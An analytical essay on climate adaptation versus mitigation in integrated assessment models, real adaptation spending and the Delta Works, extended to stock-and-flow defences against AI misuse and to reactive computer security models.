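Felgenhauer and Webster treated uncertainty more simply. They kept perfect foresight in their model and ran it repeatedly with different assumptions about adaptation. Each run gives the best plan if its assumptions are true, but that plan may not be the best for someone who doesn't know whether they are.

Their main change to the later AD-DICE is the equation for what defences achieve:

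protection from stock = θ₁ + θ₂ × ln(defences ÷ ordinary capital)

The logarithm means each doubling of defences adds the same amount of protection, so going from 1 unit to 2 helps as much as going from 2 to 4. Because Felgenhauer and Webster's formula divides by ordinary capital, such as factories and buildings, defences have to grow with the economy to keep giving the same protection, unlike in AD-WITCH. The formula cannot describe a country with no defences, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

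In the reference case, the elasticity between stock and flow is 2 and the flow share is 0.49, which gives:

share of damage prevented = (0.49 × √flow + 0.51 × √stock)^1.6

Here "flow" and "stock" mean the protection that each kind of adaptation provides. Doubling both raises total protection by only 74%, because Felgenhauer and Webster assume diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.8. The rest of their model follows the later AD-DICE, so this exponent supports the earlier explanation that AD-DICE's planner starts at once because the first steps are cheap.

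In the reference case, stock adaptation prevents more damage than flow adaptation and has higher net benefits. Felgenhauer and Webster chose θ₁ and θ₂ to reproduce the spending on each kind that Agrawala and colleagues had reported, so this result is not independent evidence in favour of stock.

The flow share represents how much of the damage is best dealt with by short-lived measures. Felgenhauer and Webster tried 0.2, 0.49 and 0.8, each with elasticities from 0.5 to 4. The flow share affected the mix more than the elasticity did, and with a share of 0.49 the elasticity made almost no difference. The general formula for combining two inputs shows why. If a unit of protection costs the same from either kind, the cheapest mix contains this much flow for each unit of stock:

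| Flow share | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 16 | 256 |

A high elasticity lets the planner concentrate on whichever kind works better. When both work about equally well, concentrating on either gains little. In Felgenhauer and Webster's model, the costs differ and change over time, so the mix varies less neatly than in this table.

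The planner adapts most when stock adaptation is more effective than flow adaptation. Mitigation takes its largest share of spending when flow adaptation is more effective, because mitigation then faces less competition from long-lived defences.

They also tested a ceiling on flow adaptation. Adding sand to a beach or watering crops more may stop working once the climate has changed enough, so they set a level of damage beyond which extra flow spending achieves nothing. When damage reaches that level, flow adaptation falls quickly. In every run with a ceiling, the planner mitigates more to make up for part of the loss.

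Stock adaptation makes up for very little of it. Stock adaptation rises slightly with an elasticity of 4 but falls with an elasticity of 0.5, because at the lower value defences are less useful without flow adaptation. A government that plans to rely on emergency measures and build defences if those measures fail may therefore find the defences less useful than it expected.

Felgenhauer and Webster compare spending on mitigation, stock adaptation and flow adaptation over 2015–2115, discounted at 3%, across twelve combinations of flow share, elasticity and ceiling. Mitigation accounts for about half or more of the total in all twelve. Flow adaptation accounts for less than 10% in two-thirds of them, and exceeds stock adaptation only when the flow share is 0.8 and there is no ceiling.

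They suggest that governments unsure whether flow adaptation has a ceiling should probably mitigate more and build more defences before reaching it. This is plausible, but they leave modelling an unsure planner for later work. They also advise trying all three kinds of response early, partly to find out how well each one works. In the flood barrier example, by contrast, the city learns by waiting. Twenty years of rainfall records may show how bad floods will get, but someone has to build a new kind of barrier to find out whether it works.

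### An early start for a long-lived stock

Wang and McCarl (2011), in *Inter-Temporal Investment in Climate Change Adaptation and Mitigation*, built another version of DICE with a stock of planned adaptation. They later published the work in a journal as *Temporal investment in climate change adaptation and mitigation* (2013). In the 2011 version, a fifth of damage is impossible to prevent:

share of damage prevented = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−1.43 × stock))

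The adaptation stock starts at zero and wears out at 10% a year. The planner begins investing in it immediately, and adaptation takes more than half of all climate spending for about 220 years. Until 2230, mitigation spending is on average 55% lower than it would be without adaptation.

Bosello had attributed the late start of adaptation in his 2008 model to treating it as a stock. Adaptation is also a stock in Wang and McCarl's model, but it starts at once. Their formula is almost the same as Bosello's, apart from the fifth of damage that nobody can prevent, so the different start dates must come from the costs, the damage or other parts of the models.

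Wang and McCarl also varied the wear rate. At 50% a year, only 0.1% of a defence is left after one ten-year period, so the stock is practically a flow. The planner then invested less, and the results moved closer to those of the original AD-DICE. In this model, the planner invests more in adaptation when it lasts longer, and greater durability doesn't prevent an early start.

The claim that adaptation should dominate for two centuries is much less secure. Wang and McCarl based their formula on a review by Martin Parry and colleagues, which put unavoidable damage at about a fifth of the total in 2030 but possibly two-thirds in the longer term. They used one-fifth throughout, and when they raised that share, the planner adapted less and mitigated more. They took the 1.43 from a remark in the same review that the first 10% of damage is disproportionately cheap to avoid, but that remark could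 justify many other values. The model also leaves out extreme events.

### When warming makes a catastrophe more likely

In *Advancement report on adaptation and damage functions in the WITCH model*, Bosello, De Cian and Ferranna (2013) added the risk of a catastrophe, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, to AD-WITCH. They set its probability at 16% for 3°C of warming, with each further degree adding more than the last. They chose this figure over William Nordhaus's 4.8% because of newer research on tipping points. The catastrophe costs each region 25% of its output.

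The planner in each region acts on expected damage:

expected damage = (1 − p) × ordinary damage ÷ (1 + A) + p × catastrophe damage

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and A is the total amount of adaptation. Mitigation lowers p, but A appears only in the first term. At 3.6°C, ordinary damage is about 4% of world output and p is 24%. Without adaptation, expected damage is 9% of output. One unit of A lowers it to 7.5%, and even unlimited adaptation would leave 6%.

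In the model, defensive capital cannot substitute for a lower probability of catastrophe because no defence reduces a catastrophe's cost. Bosello and colleagues argue that a catastrophe is by definition beyond what people can cope with, but this is a strong assumption. If defences could cut the loss from 25% of output to about 22%, they would be worth as much as lowering the probability from 24% to 21%. Whether any defence could do this depends on the catastrophe. People can retreat from a coast that an ice-sheet collapse will flood over centuries, but they would have far fewer options if the climate changed abruptly.

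The regions act separately, which in earlier versions meant almost no mitigation. The risk of catastrophe changes that:

| | Without catastrophe risk | With catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 | 84 billion tonnes | 58 billion tonnes |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.6°C | 3.3°C |
| Probability of catastrophe in 2100 | 24% | 21% |
| Adaptation spending overtakes mitigation spending | 2050 | after 2085 |
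| Reduction in emission cuts because people can adapt | 48% | under 1% |

The probabilities in the table are those implied by each level of warming, even in the first column, where regions ignore the risk. The bottom row shows most clearly that being able to adapt makes regions cut emissions much less when they ignore the risk, but makes almost no difference when they consider it, because adapting does nothing about the damage they fear most. The extra cuts they make because of the risk lower the probability by only three percentage points. Large emitters such as China and the United States cut most, while some smaller ones, including sub-Saharan Africa, emit more and leave the effort to others.

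In Europe, adaptation spending falls by 34% over the century, while mitigation spending rises by 57%. In the Middle East and North Africa, adaptation spending falls by 28% and mitigation spending rises by 6%. The mix of adaptation hardly changes in either region. Most European adaptation spending still goes to defensive capital, followed by reactive measures and then adaptive capacity. Adaptive capacity has a larger share in the Middle East and North Africa.

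Bosello and colleagues explain the fall by the damage that mitigation prevents. But in their comparison, having mitigation available reduces adaptation spending by only 2.5% in western Europe and 3.4% in eastern Europe. Much of the fall probably comes from the term (1 − p) in the equation, which counts ordinary damage only if there is no catastrophe. A 21% risk of catastrophe therefore removes about a fifth of the damage that adaptation could reduce. In reality, people would still need treatment for heat illness after an ice sheet collapsed, so the model is a poor guide to how far a risk of catastrophe should reduce spending on ordinary defences.

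The result differs in other models. Bosello and colleagues describe one by Ingham, Ma and Ulph in which a higher risk always leads to more mitigation and more adaptation. As in Bosello and colleagues' own model, only mitigation lowers the risk and only adaptation lowers the damage.

The WITCH study also leaves out learning. Regions know the probability of a catastrophe and subtract the expected loss from their income each year, but the catastrophe never happens and no warning arrives. The study gives a reason to cut emissions early, but it doesn't show how long it is safe to wait for more evidence.

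### Which measures are worth taking early

Some decisions cannot wait for better information. A city that needs a new hospital this year has to choose a site and a height for the ground floor without knowing how high floods will be in 2060. Suppose raising the floor costs 10 during construction and 40 afterwards, and the hospital has an even chance of needing it. Waiting costs 20 on average, so the city should raise the floor now.

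Fankhauser, Smith and Tol (1999), in *Weathering climate change*, proposed simple rules for such cases. They recommended early action for long-lived investments that are hard to undo, such as infrastructure and coastal development. Owners can make these stronger from the start, or build them to last a shorter time and replace them sooner. A shorter life raises the yearly cost, as in the earlier sea wall example, but lets the owner change the design earlier.

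Eisenack and Paschen later studied investments whose design is fixed at construction. They found that greater uncertainty calls for making short-lived investments more robust but long-lived ones less robust. A faster-changing climate has the opposite effects.

Fankhauser and his co-authors also favour better information and systems flexible enough to cope with shocks. To see the value of flexibility in the flood barrier example, suppose the city could buy the land, finish the design and prepare the site in advance, so that the barrier would be ready almost as soon as it was needed. The average gain from waiting would then rise from 25 to 50, so the city should be willing to pay up to 25 extra for these preparations, despite a 50% chance that it will never build the barrier.

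According to Fankhauser and his co-authors, many early measures could be worthwhile whatever happens to the climate. Repairing leaking water pipes, for example, saves water even if droughts get no worse, so a city has little to gain from waiting to find out whether they will. *A strategic approach to adaptation in Europe* similarly recommends early action on measures with immediate benefits, such as water efficiency, and on infrastructure and planning decisions with long-term consequences.

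Irreversible harm is another reason to act early. Although a city can rebuild flooded offices, it cannot bring back people who drown before the barrier is finished. Counting those deaths increases the high loss, which favours building first whenever defences take time to build.

Governments and owners may not do what rules like these recommend. According to *Efficient adaptation to climate change*, we can expect people to adapt once damage has occurred, but it is less clear that many will do so beforehand.

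## 2015–2026: later models and the record of adaptation actually built

In the 2010 version of AD-WITCH, the planner put off nearly all adaptation until after 2030. Adaptation starts sooner in the newest model that includes both stock and flow adaptation, and governments already spend far more on it than the planner in the 2010 model would have.

### AD-MERGE and an earlier start

*Will Adaptation Delay the Transition to Clean Energy Systems?* (Bahn, de Bruin and Fertel, 2019) added stock and flow adaptation to MERGE, a model with a detailed energy sector, and found that optimal adaptation delays the move to clean energy but does not prevent it. *AD-MERGE 2.0* (Amirmoeini, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of regions from nine to 15 and re-estimated damage and adaptation.

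Their equations closely resemble those of the later AD-DICE and AD-WITCH models, including the exponent that, when below 1, makes the first steps of protection cheap.

The calibration has changed more than the equations. Amirmoeini and colleagues considered six kinds of damage: river floods, coastal floods, energy demand, lost labour productivity, health and tourism. For each, they estimated what stock and flow adaptation would cost in each region and how much damage it could prevent, over a range of temperatures. Bosello and colleagues had fitted AD-WITCH only at 2.5°C, while the new model also uses some evidence for lower temperatures.

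That evidence is still thin. Amirmoeini and colleagues call existing estimates of the cost and effectiveness of adaptation "mostly outdated", and acknowledge that their own rely on limited data and model-specific assumptions. They compared their regional costs for 2035 with figures from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), but only by rank, because the two cover different kinds of damage. The comparison is a weak test because it includes only five regions. Both sets of figures rank Eurasia outside Russia lowest and the Middle East second lowest, but Africa ranks highest in AD-MERGE 2.0 and in the middle in UNEP's modelled costs.

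The main results for 2100 are as follows. Climate cost means residual damage plus adaptation spending, as a share of world output:

| | Warming | Climate cost without adaptation | Climate cost with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new climate policy | 3.6°C | about 10% | no run |
| Current policies | 2.3°C (2.4°C with adaptation) | 6.0% | under 2% |
| Announced pledges | 2.0°C | 5.2% | under 2% |

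Adaptation therefore prevents more than two-thirds of the damage under current policies, compared with about half in the AD-WITCH reference scenario. Amirmoeini and colleagues also report that adaptation's benefits are three times its costs, but the ratio must be higher than that in 2100 under current policies. At three to one, preventing the entire 6% of damage would cost 2% of output, which is more than the total in the table. In the OECD comparison of AD-DICE and AD-WITCH, the benefits over the century were only about twice the costs.

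These returns assume that every region adapts perfectly, with full knowledge of future damage. Even then, residual damage in Africa and India stays above 3% of output in the scenario with announced pledges.

Adaptation begins in 2020 in the AD-MERGE 2.0 runs that allow it. Investment in stock adaptation is larger than flow spending at first, and the two later converge. The AD-WITCH planner spends almost nothing before 2035. Higher damage is a likely reason for the difference. At 3.6°C, gross damage is about 10% of output in AD-MERGE 2.0 and about 4% in AD-WITCH. Doubling the damage in AD-WITCH raised adaptation spending in 2030 about twelvefold. The AD-MERGE 2.0 damage estimate may still be too low, because it leaves out farming and extreme weather.

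The finding that investment in stock comes before flow spending has therefore held up, but this is not independent confirmation. Amirmoeini and colleagues built on the framework that de Bruin and the OECD team developed, and de Bruin worked on both models.

AD-MERGE 2.0 does not test whether mitigation should start before adaptation. Its scenarios take their emission policies largely from the International Energy Agency's projections of current policies and announced pledges. Amirmoeini and colleagues leave a full study of the best combination of mitigation and adaptation to future work.

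Their runs suggest that adaptation affects the timing of emission cuts more than the 2010 results implied. Under current policies, allowing adaptation delays the fall in emissions by nearly two decades. In AD-WITCH, the planner's emissions were almost the same until 2030 with or without adaptation. Amirmoeini and colleagues argue that the delay does not justify postponing mitigation, because real governments will not adapt as well as the model's regions do.

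WITCH is still in use. CMCC, the Italian climate research centre that helped to develop it, says that damage in the model depends on investment in adaptation, but does not distinguish stock from flow. Of the WITCH papers CMCC lists, only the first version of *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, from 2011, has "adaptation" in its title. The case for starting mitigation first still rests mainly on the older model runs.

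### Defences that already exist

AD-WITCH starts with no defensive capital, but real countries have been building defences against storms and floods for centuries. In *Seawalls and Stilts*, Fried (2022) estimated how much of this capital the United States has.

Her model treats storms as chance events that strike some places and miss others, whereas AD-WITCH subtracts a smooth loss from each region's income. In her model, adaptation is a stock, such as a sea wall or the stilts under a house. The model has no separate flow adaptation, so the alternative to building defences is paying for repairs after each storm.

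Fried infers that adaptation makes up about 1% of all US capital, and she values it at roughly $800 billion in *Adaptation could reduce damage from climate-driven storms by a third* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2021). In the AD-WITCH reference scenario, OECD countries together spend about $10 billion on adaptation of all kinds between 2010 and 2050. If the US defences wore out at only 2% a year, replacing what wore out would cost $16 billion a year.

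Much of the difference arises because American sea walls also protect against storms that would happen without climate change, while AD-WITCH includes only the damage from warming. Existing defences also favour adapting early to climate change, because they can make the first step cheap. A city with a levee can often raise it by half a metre for much less than a new one would cost.

Fried expects adaptation to cut storm damage by a third by the end of the century, if incentives to adapt grow along with the threat. The net saving, after the cost of the defences, is 11%. If both percentages refer to the same damage, the defences cost about 22% of it and prevent $1.50 of damage per dollar spent, far less than adaptation does in AD-MERGE 2.0.

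### What countries need and what they spend

Each year, UNEP compares the money developing countries need for adaptation with the money they receive. According to Global Issues' *The world is not ready* (2026), the November 2026 comparison puts the need at about $305 billion a year by 2035. International public finance for adaptation was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, only about $1 billion more than the year before.

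Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* adds UNEP's estimate that developing countries' own governments spend about $50 billion a year. These are the amounts beside two from AD-WITCH:

| | Billions of dollars a year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's spending in 2035, 2010 reference scenario | 2 | World, 2005 prices |
| Regions' spending in 2030, revised model with high damage and a 0.1% discount rate | 217 | World, 2005 prices |
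| UNEP's estimate of need by 2035 | 305 | Developing countries, before future inflation |
| International public finance, 2024 | 28–32 | Developing countries |
| Domestic public spending | 50 | Developing countries |

Inflation explains little of the gap. The planner's $2 billion is a little over $3 billion at today's US consumer prices. UNEP's estimate of need is still about ninety times that amount, and public spending in developing countries, from both sources, is more than twenty times that amount.

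A narrower definition of who has to adapt doesn't explain the gap either. AD-WITCH covers the whole world, while UNEP leaves out rich countries and most of the private sector's needs, which Down To Earth reports could add another $260 billion a year.

However, "need" means something different in each case. The planner only weighs costs against discounted damage. *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (Neufeldt, Hammill and colleagues, 2025) defines the adaptation gap as the difference between the adaptation a society has carried out and a goal it has set. A society can choose a goal that prevents more damage than the planner would pay to prevent, perhaps because it wants to protect poor people whose losses are small in dollars.

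Estimates also depend on the method. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* put the need in 2035 at $310 billion a year based on modelled costs, and at $365 billion based on what countries had requested in their national plans. These two figures are much closer to each other than either is to AD-WITCH's. Enrica De Cian, who helped to build AD-WITCH, also contributed to the report's finance chapter.

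Damage assumptions alone could account for most of the difference. With high damage and a low discount rate, regions in the revised AD-WITCH spend $217 billion in 2030, or around $350 billion at today's prices. This figure is another reason not to treat the $2 billion as a budget, but it does not confirm UNEP's estimate, which covers fewer countries and different measures.

Actual spending is also hard to interpret. Down To Earth reports that UNEP examined 111 investments by 13 climate funds and facilities. Only 15 had a strong adaptation rationale. Resilience was a secondary benefit in 75, and the other 21 had no direct focus on adaptation. Some of the money that governments count as adaptation therefore buys little protection. Families and farmers also pay for measures that never appear in public accounts.

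By these figures, governments are falling short of their stated goals. In 2025, countries called for international adaptation finance to triple by 2035, which would bring it to between $85 billion and $120 billion a year, or 20% to 29% of the inflation-adjusted need. The totals do not separate stock from flow adaptation, so they cannot show whether countries are building long-lived defences early enough.

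### Why governments act late

Elections give governments one reason to wait for damage instead of preparing for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, a 2009 paper, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in US counties with how those counties voted in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The federal government was spending roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness.

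The $15 is an average for the programmes that existed, so a much larger budget might not have earned the same return. The voting results may arise because voters undervalue preparedness, or because they do not notice it, since a relief cheque is easier to see than a flood that did not happen. If they do not notice it, publicity might help.

Relief can also weaken the incentive for local governments and owners to protect themselves. In the 2019 version of her study, Fried found that federal disaster aid substantially reduces investment in adaptation, because places hit by a storm pay only part of the cost. In the 2020 draft, she concluded that federal subsidies for adaptation more than offset this effect. A government that promises relief can therefore still get defences built early, but it has to pay for some of them.

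Poor countries often cannot do that. Low-income countries may need to spend about 4% of their output on adaptation, according to Down To Earth. Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026) reports that 55% of adaptation finance in 2024 came as loans, about half of them on commercial terms, and that many of the recipient countries already struggle with debt. More money alone would not be enough, because weak institutions also prevent countries from turning their plans into working projects, according to a UNEP warning reported by allAfrica.

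Waiting and paying for the damage is difficult because the money must be available when a disaster happens. In the first funding round of the international fund for loss and damage, 119 developing countries requested $2.8 billion, but the fund had initially set aside $342 million.

### The Delta Works

Hakai Magazine's *Adapting to Climate Change Will Only Get More Expensive* describes a study of infrastructure by Chinowsky and colleagues. In that study, an owner who puts a beach house on stilts only after a flood is adapting reactively, no matter how long the stilts last.

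The Dutch did the same on a national scale. On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm surge from the North Sea broke through the dikes in the southwestern Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Engineers at the national water agency had warned since the late 1930s that many dikes were too low, but war and then reconstruction took priority. Three weeks after the flood, the government appointed a commission to plan new defences.

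The mathematician David van Dantzig calculated for the commission how high the dikes should be by weighing the cost of raising them further against the expected flood losses this would prevent. The climate models later used a similar approach for stock adaptation. The flood persuaded the government to pay for protection against a danger experts already knew about.

The work then took decades:

| | Completed | Time since the flood |
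|---|---|---|
| Closing of the last breach in the dikes | November 1953 | 9 months |
| First storm barrier, on the Hollandse IJssel | 1958 | 5 years |
| Eastern Scheldt barrier | 1986 | 33 years |
| Maeslant barrier, near Rotterdam | 1997 | 44 years |

Engineering caused only part of the delay. The government had planned to close the Eastern Scheldt, a large sea inlet, with a solid dam. Fishermen and environmentalists objected, and in the 1970s the government switched to a barrier with gates that stay open in ordinary weather. The new design took longer and cost more, but it preserved the tidal waters. A model with a fixed build lag leaves out delays caused by people changing their minds about what to build.

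In AD-WITCH, defences take five years to start working, and in AD-MERGE 2.0 they bring benefits within a ten-year period. The first Dutch barrier fits either assumption, but the Eastern Scheldt barrier took too long to fit them. For 33 years, the people it was meant to protect depended on older dikes that the Dutch had repaired and strengthened. No flood on the scale of 1953 struck in that time.

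## 2023–2025: the same question asked about AI harms

In late 2023, writers on AI began to ask which defences society should have in place before a dangerous capability spreads, and which can wait until incidents show the need. They argued in words rather than equations, although computer security researchers already had formal models of the choice and had found conditions under which waiting for attacks is a good strategy.

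### Preparing for AI as well as restricting it

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means continuing to develop technology quickly but favouring the kinds that help people protect themselves. The climate equivalent is early investment in adaptation research. A start-up programme later adopted the idea. The programme pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies, according to 80,000 Hours.

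Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) draw the parallel with climate directly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. The counterpart of mitigation is "capability modification", or changing what developers build or who can use it, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it in stages.

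Their framework divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to where each interrupts a chain of events. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing fake emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to get into the company's computers. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes the attempt fail, perhaps because the company has trained its staff to spot such emails. Remedy limits the consequences once the criminal is inside, for example if the company has planted misleading documents on its servers.

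Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will become more important because restricting capabilities will become harder. In 2020, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), describes how this falling cost affects defenders. At first, only a few organisations can afford to build a model with a given dangerous capability, but often only a couple of years later, a similar model runs on a good laptop. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do and have a limited time to prepare. The buffer resembles warning time, but it starts with evidence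 of a capability, which may come well before any harm.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their policy advice on "resilience", which they define as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort proposals for resilience into four groups. Three would help however AI develops, just as repairing leaking water pipes is useful whether or not a drought comes. These include early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They think the fourth group, which includes releasing models openly, would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

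### Sorting the defences by how long they last

None of these works divides AI defences into stock and flow. Agrawala and colleagues' test for climate adaptation, whether the benefits outlast the period of payment, can do so. Applying it within the three stages that Bernardi and colleagues describe gives this table:

| | Stock | Flow | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Systems for screening DNA orders | Prosecuting offenders | Trials of whether a model helps people make bioweapons |
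| Defence | Hardened software | Patching, regular staff training | New tools for finding software flaws |
| Remedy | Pathogen monitoring, hospital generators, stores of masks | Incident response, refunds to fraud victims, rerun elections | Drugs that work against many viruses |

Companies that make DNA to order use DNA screening to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. Pathogen monitoring means looking for early signs of an outbreak so that health services can respond sooner.

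The bottom row includes stocks because some remedies have to be built before the harm occurs. A generator does not prevent a cyberattack on the power grid, but it keeps a hospital running afterwards, only if the hospital installed it beforehand. So a government that plans to cope with harm after it happens may still have to start building now.

Some measures fit more than one column. Patching is a recurring cost because people keep finding new flaws, but each patch continues to close one hole. A DNA screening system lasts for years, while checking orders and updating the list of dangerous sequences cost money every year. The length of a model's time step also matters. A patch to a program that its owner will replace in three years is a stock in a model with monthly steps and a flow in one with five-year steps.

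Flow measures often depend on stocks. An incident team can restore a hospital's records only if the hospital has kept backups. No amount of emergency spending can replace missing backups, so in the climate models' terms, the elasticity of substitution between stock and flow measures is low. The elasticity may be much higher for other harms. For example, a bank can refund a fraud victim in full even if it has built no defences against fraud.

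### When waiting for attacks works

In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied real options analysis to computer security, in a paper subtitled *A Wait-and-See Approach*. Under this approach, a firm at first spends less than it would take to stop every attack, then reacts to the breaches that occur. As with the flood barrier, this works only if the firm learns something useful by waiting and can bear the losses in the meantime.

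In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled a defender who faces 25 possible attacks and can pay to block each one. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender can only estimate what each attack costs the attacker, so may misjudge which is cheapest.

In their example, the cheapest method costs the attacker an expected $15,000, and each further method costs $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. Without uncertainty, the defender should block the 11 cheapest methods, because the next one would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the $25,000 at stake.

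Böhme and Moore then compared a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more after attacks. Returns are net gains as a percentage of security spending:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences built | One chance: rounds with an attack | One chance: return | Can add later: defences built at the start | Can add later: rounds with an attack | Can add later: return |
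|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 0% | 52% | 11 | 0% | 52% |
| 1 | 12 | 2% | 31% | 9 | 6% | 53% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 16% | 35% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 33% | 19% |

When uncertainty is 1, a defender who can respond to attacks builds less in advance than one who cannot, and suffers more attacks but still gets a better return. Böhme and Moore conclude that some security breaches are a side effect of sensible spending.

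At higher uncertainty, the result supports waiting less strongly. A defender with only one chance to build does best to build nothing, because it is so unlikely to block the right methods. A defender who can respond later still builds seven defences at the start, because being able to fill gaps afterwards makes them worth having.

The conclusion depends on the size of the loss. Each attack takes 2.5% of an asset worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to let attackers reveal the weak points. The model counts only the defender's own losses. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that governments may need to intervene where poor security harms other people, as it does when criminals take over one company's computers to attack another. Similarly, an AI developer that waits for incidents may be learning from harm to its users.

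Unrecoverable costs were a reason to wait in the flood barrier example, but they can also be a reason to build more defences at the start. Böhme and Moore find that they have this effect at moderate uncertainty, if the defender can add more defences later.

Research can reduce the uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include work programmers do before releasing software. Through this work, the defender learns more about the software's flaws, and attacks become more expensive. In the table, reducing uncertainty from 4 to 1 raises the return from 35% to 53% for a defender who can respond, before subtracting the cost of the research. Early research can therefore be worthwhile even when it is too soon to build most of the defences.

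### How many attacks a defender needs to learn from

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) compared a defender who learns only from attacks with one who knows the whole system in advance but must choose a fixed plan. Their model represents a computer network as a set of links an attacker can use to move between machines. The defender's spending on a link makes it more expensive to attack.

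The reactive defender starts without knowing which links exist. After each attack, the defender moves part of the budget towards the links that the attacker used. Barth and colleagues proved that the average profit of the attacker approaches what it would be against the best fixed plan. If every link is equally hard to defend, and suitable units make that difficulty 1, the attacker's extra profit per attack is at most:

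budget × [√(ln n ÷ 2T) + (ln n + 1) ÷ T]

Here n is the number of links and T is the number of attacks so far. For a network with 100 links, the formula gives:

| Attacks so far | Largest possible extra profit per attack, as a share of the defence budget |
|---|---|
| 10 | 104% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

After ten attacks, the guarantee is worthless, because it allows a gap at least as large as the whole budget, and moving the budget around can never change the attacker's costs by more than that. After a thousand, the reactive defender does almost as well as the one who knew everything. Learning this way takes many attacks, so it can work for a bank that sees thousands of fraud attempts but not for a health service facing engineered pandemics.

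The result also holds only if the defender survives every attack, sees how it happened, and can move staff and money freely. Barth and colleagues state that reaction is a poor defence against catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which the defender can use what it has learned.

Where these conditions hold, reaction can even be better than planning. Suppose a software company finds five equally serious flaws in a product. A planner would divide the repair work equally among them, but attackers may know about only one. A company that watches the attackers can fix that one first.

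The reactive defender in this model has the same budget as the planner. The proof therefore concerns where to spend money on defence, and does not justify waiting for an attack before creating a defence budget. Barth and colleagues advise companies to install monitoring tools and set up a laboratory for testing patches quickly. Both have to exist before the attack, much like the adaptive capacity in the later version of AD-WITCH.

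### When building has to come first

Some AI harms do not meet the conditions for learning from attacks, including those whose defences take a long time to build. Suppose that securing a country's hospitals against AI-assisted hacking takes 36 months, and that the adaptation buffer, the time before the capability spreads beyond leading developers, is 24 months (both figures are invented). If work starts as soon as the capability appears at a leading developer, hospitals are exposed for 12 months. If it starts only after the capability has spread and the first hospital has been hacked, they are exposed for at least 36 months.

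Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers could do so by forecasting the capability earlier. In the hospital example, each month gained either way removes a month of exposure. Preparing contracts and plans in advance would also reduce exposure by shortening the work.

The buffer may be much shorter than Toner's couple of years. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. With a four-month buffer, the hospitals would be exposed for 32 months even if work began the day the capability appeared, so the government would have to start almost three years earlier to be ready in time. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call for urgent investment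 in resilience, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids.

Another reason to build defences first is that a capability is hard to contain once it has spread. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to promote open release cautiously while being ready to change course. If the dangers turn out to be greater than expected, a government can stop future releases but cannot recall the models people have already downloaded.

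Some social effects may also be hard to undo. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of rapid automation that causes mass unemployment and then political instability. Helping workers early would be easier than restoring stability later.

The most direct reason to build defences early is that the losses could be very large. Toner considers attacks that could kill thousands or millions of people, such as the release of a new bioweapon. Relying on the first attack to show where the weaknesses are means accepting those deaths.

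Defenders may be able to get the information in other ways. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that research could similarly show whether the misalignment risk is real. If they are right, waiting before taking costly precautions has value. But the astronomers did not have to wait for an impact to get their answer, so the comparison supports early research and testing more strongly than waiting for incidents.

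A government can expect large losses and still not know which defence to build. In Böhme and Moore's model, when uncertainty is highest, blocking particular threats in advance is poor value unless the defender can respond later. Measures that work against many threats avoid part of this problem. Masks help against any airborne disease, and backups help whether a hacker or a fire destroys the records. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that restricting access to dangerous materials works against terrorists seeking bioweapons, whether or not they use AI.

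### Mitigation without the inertia

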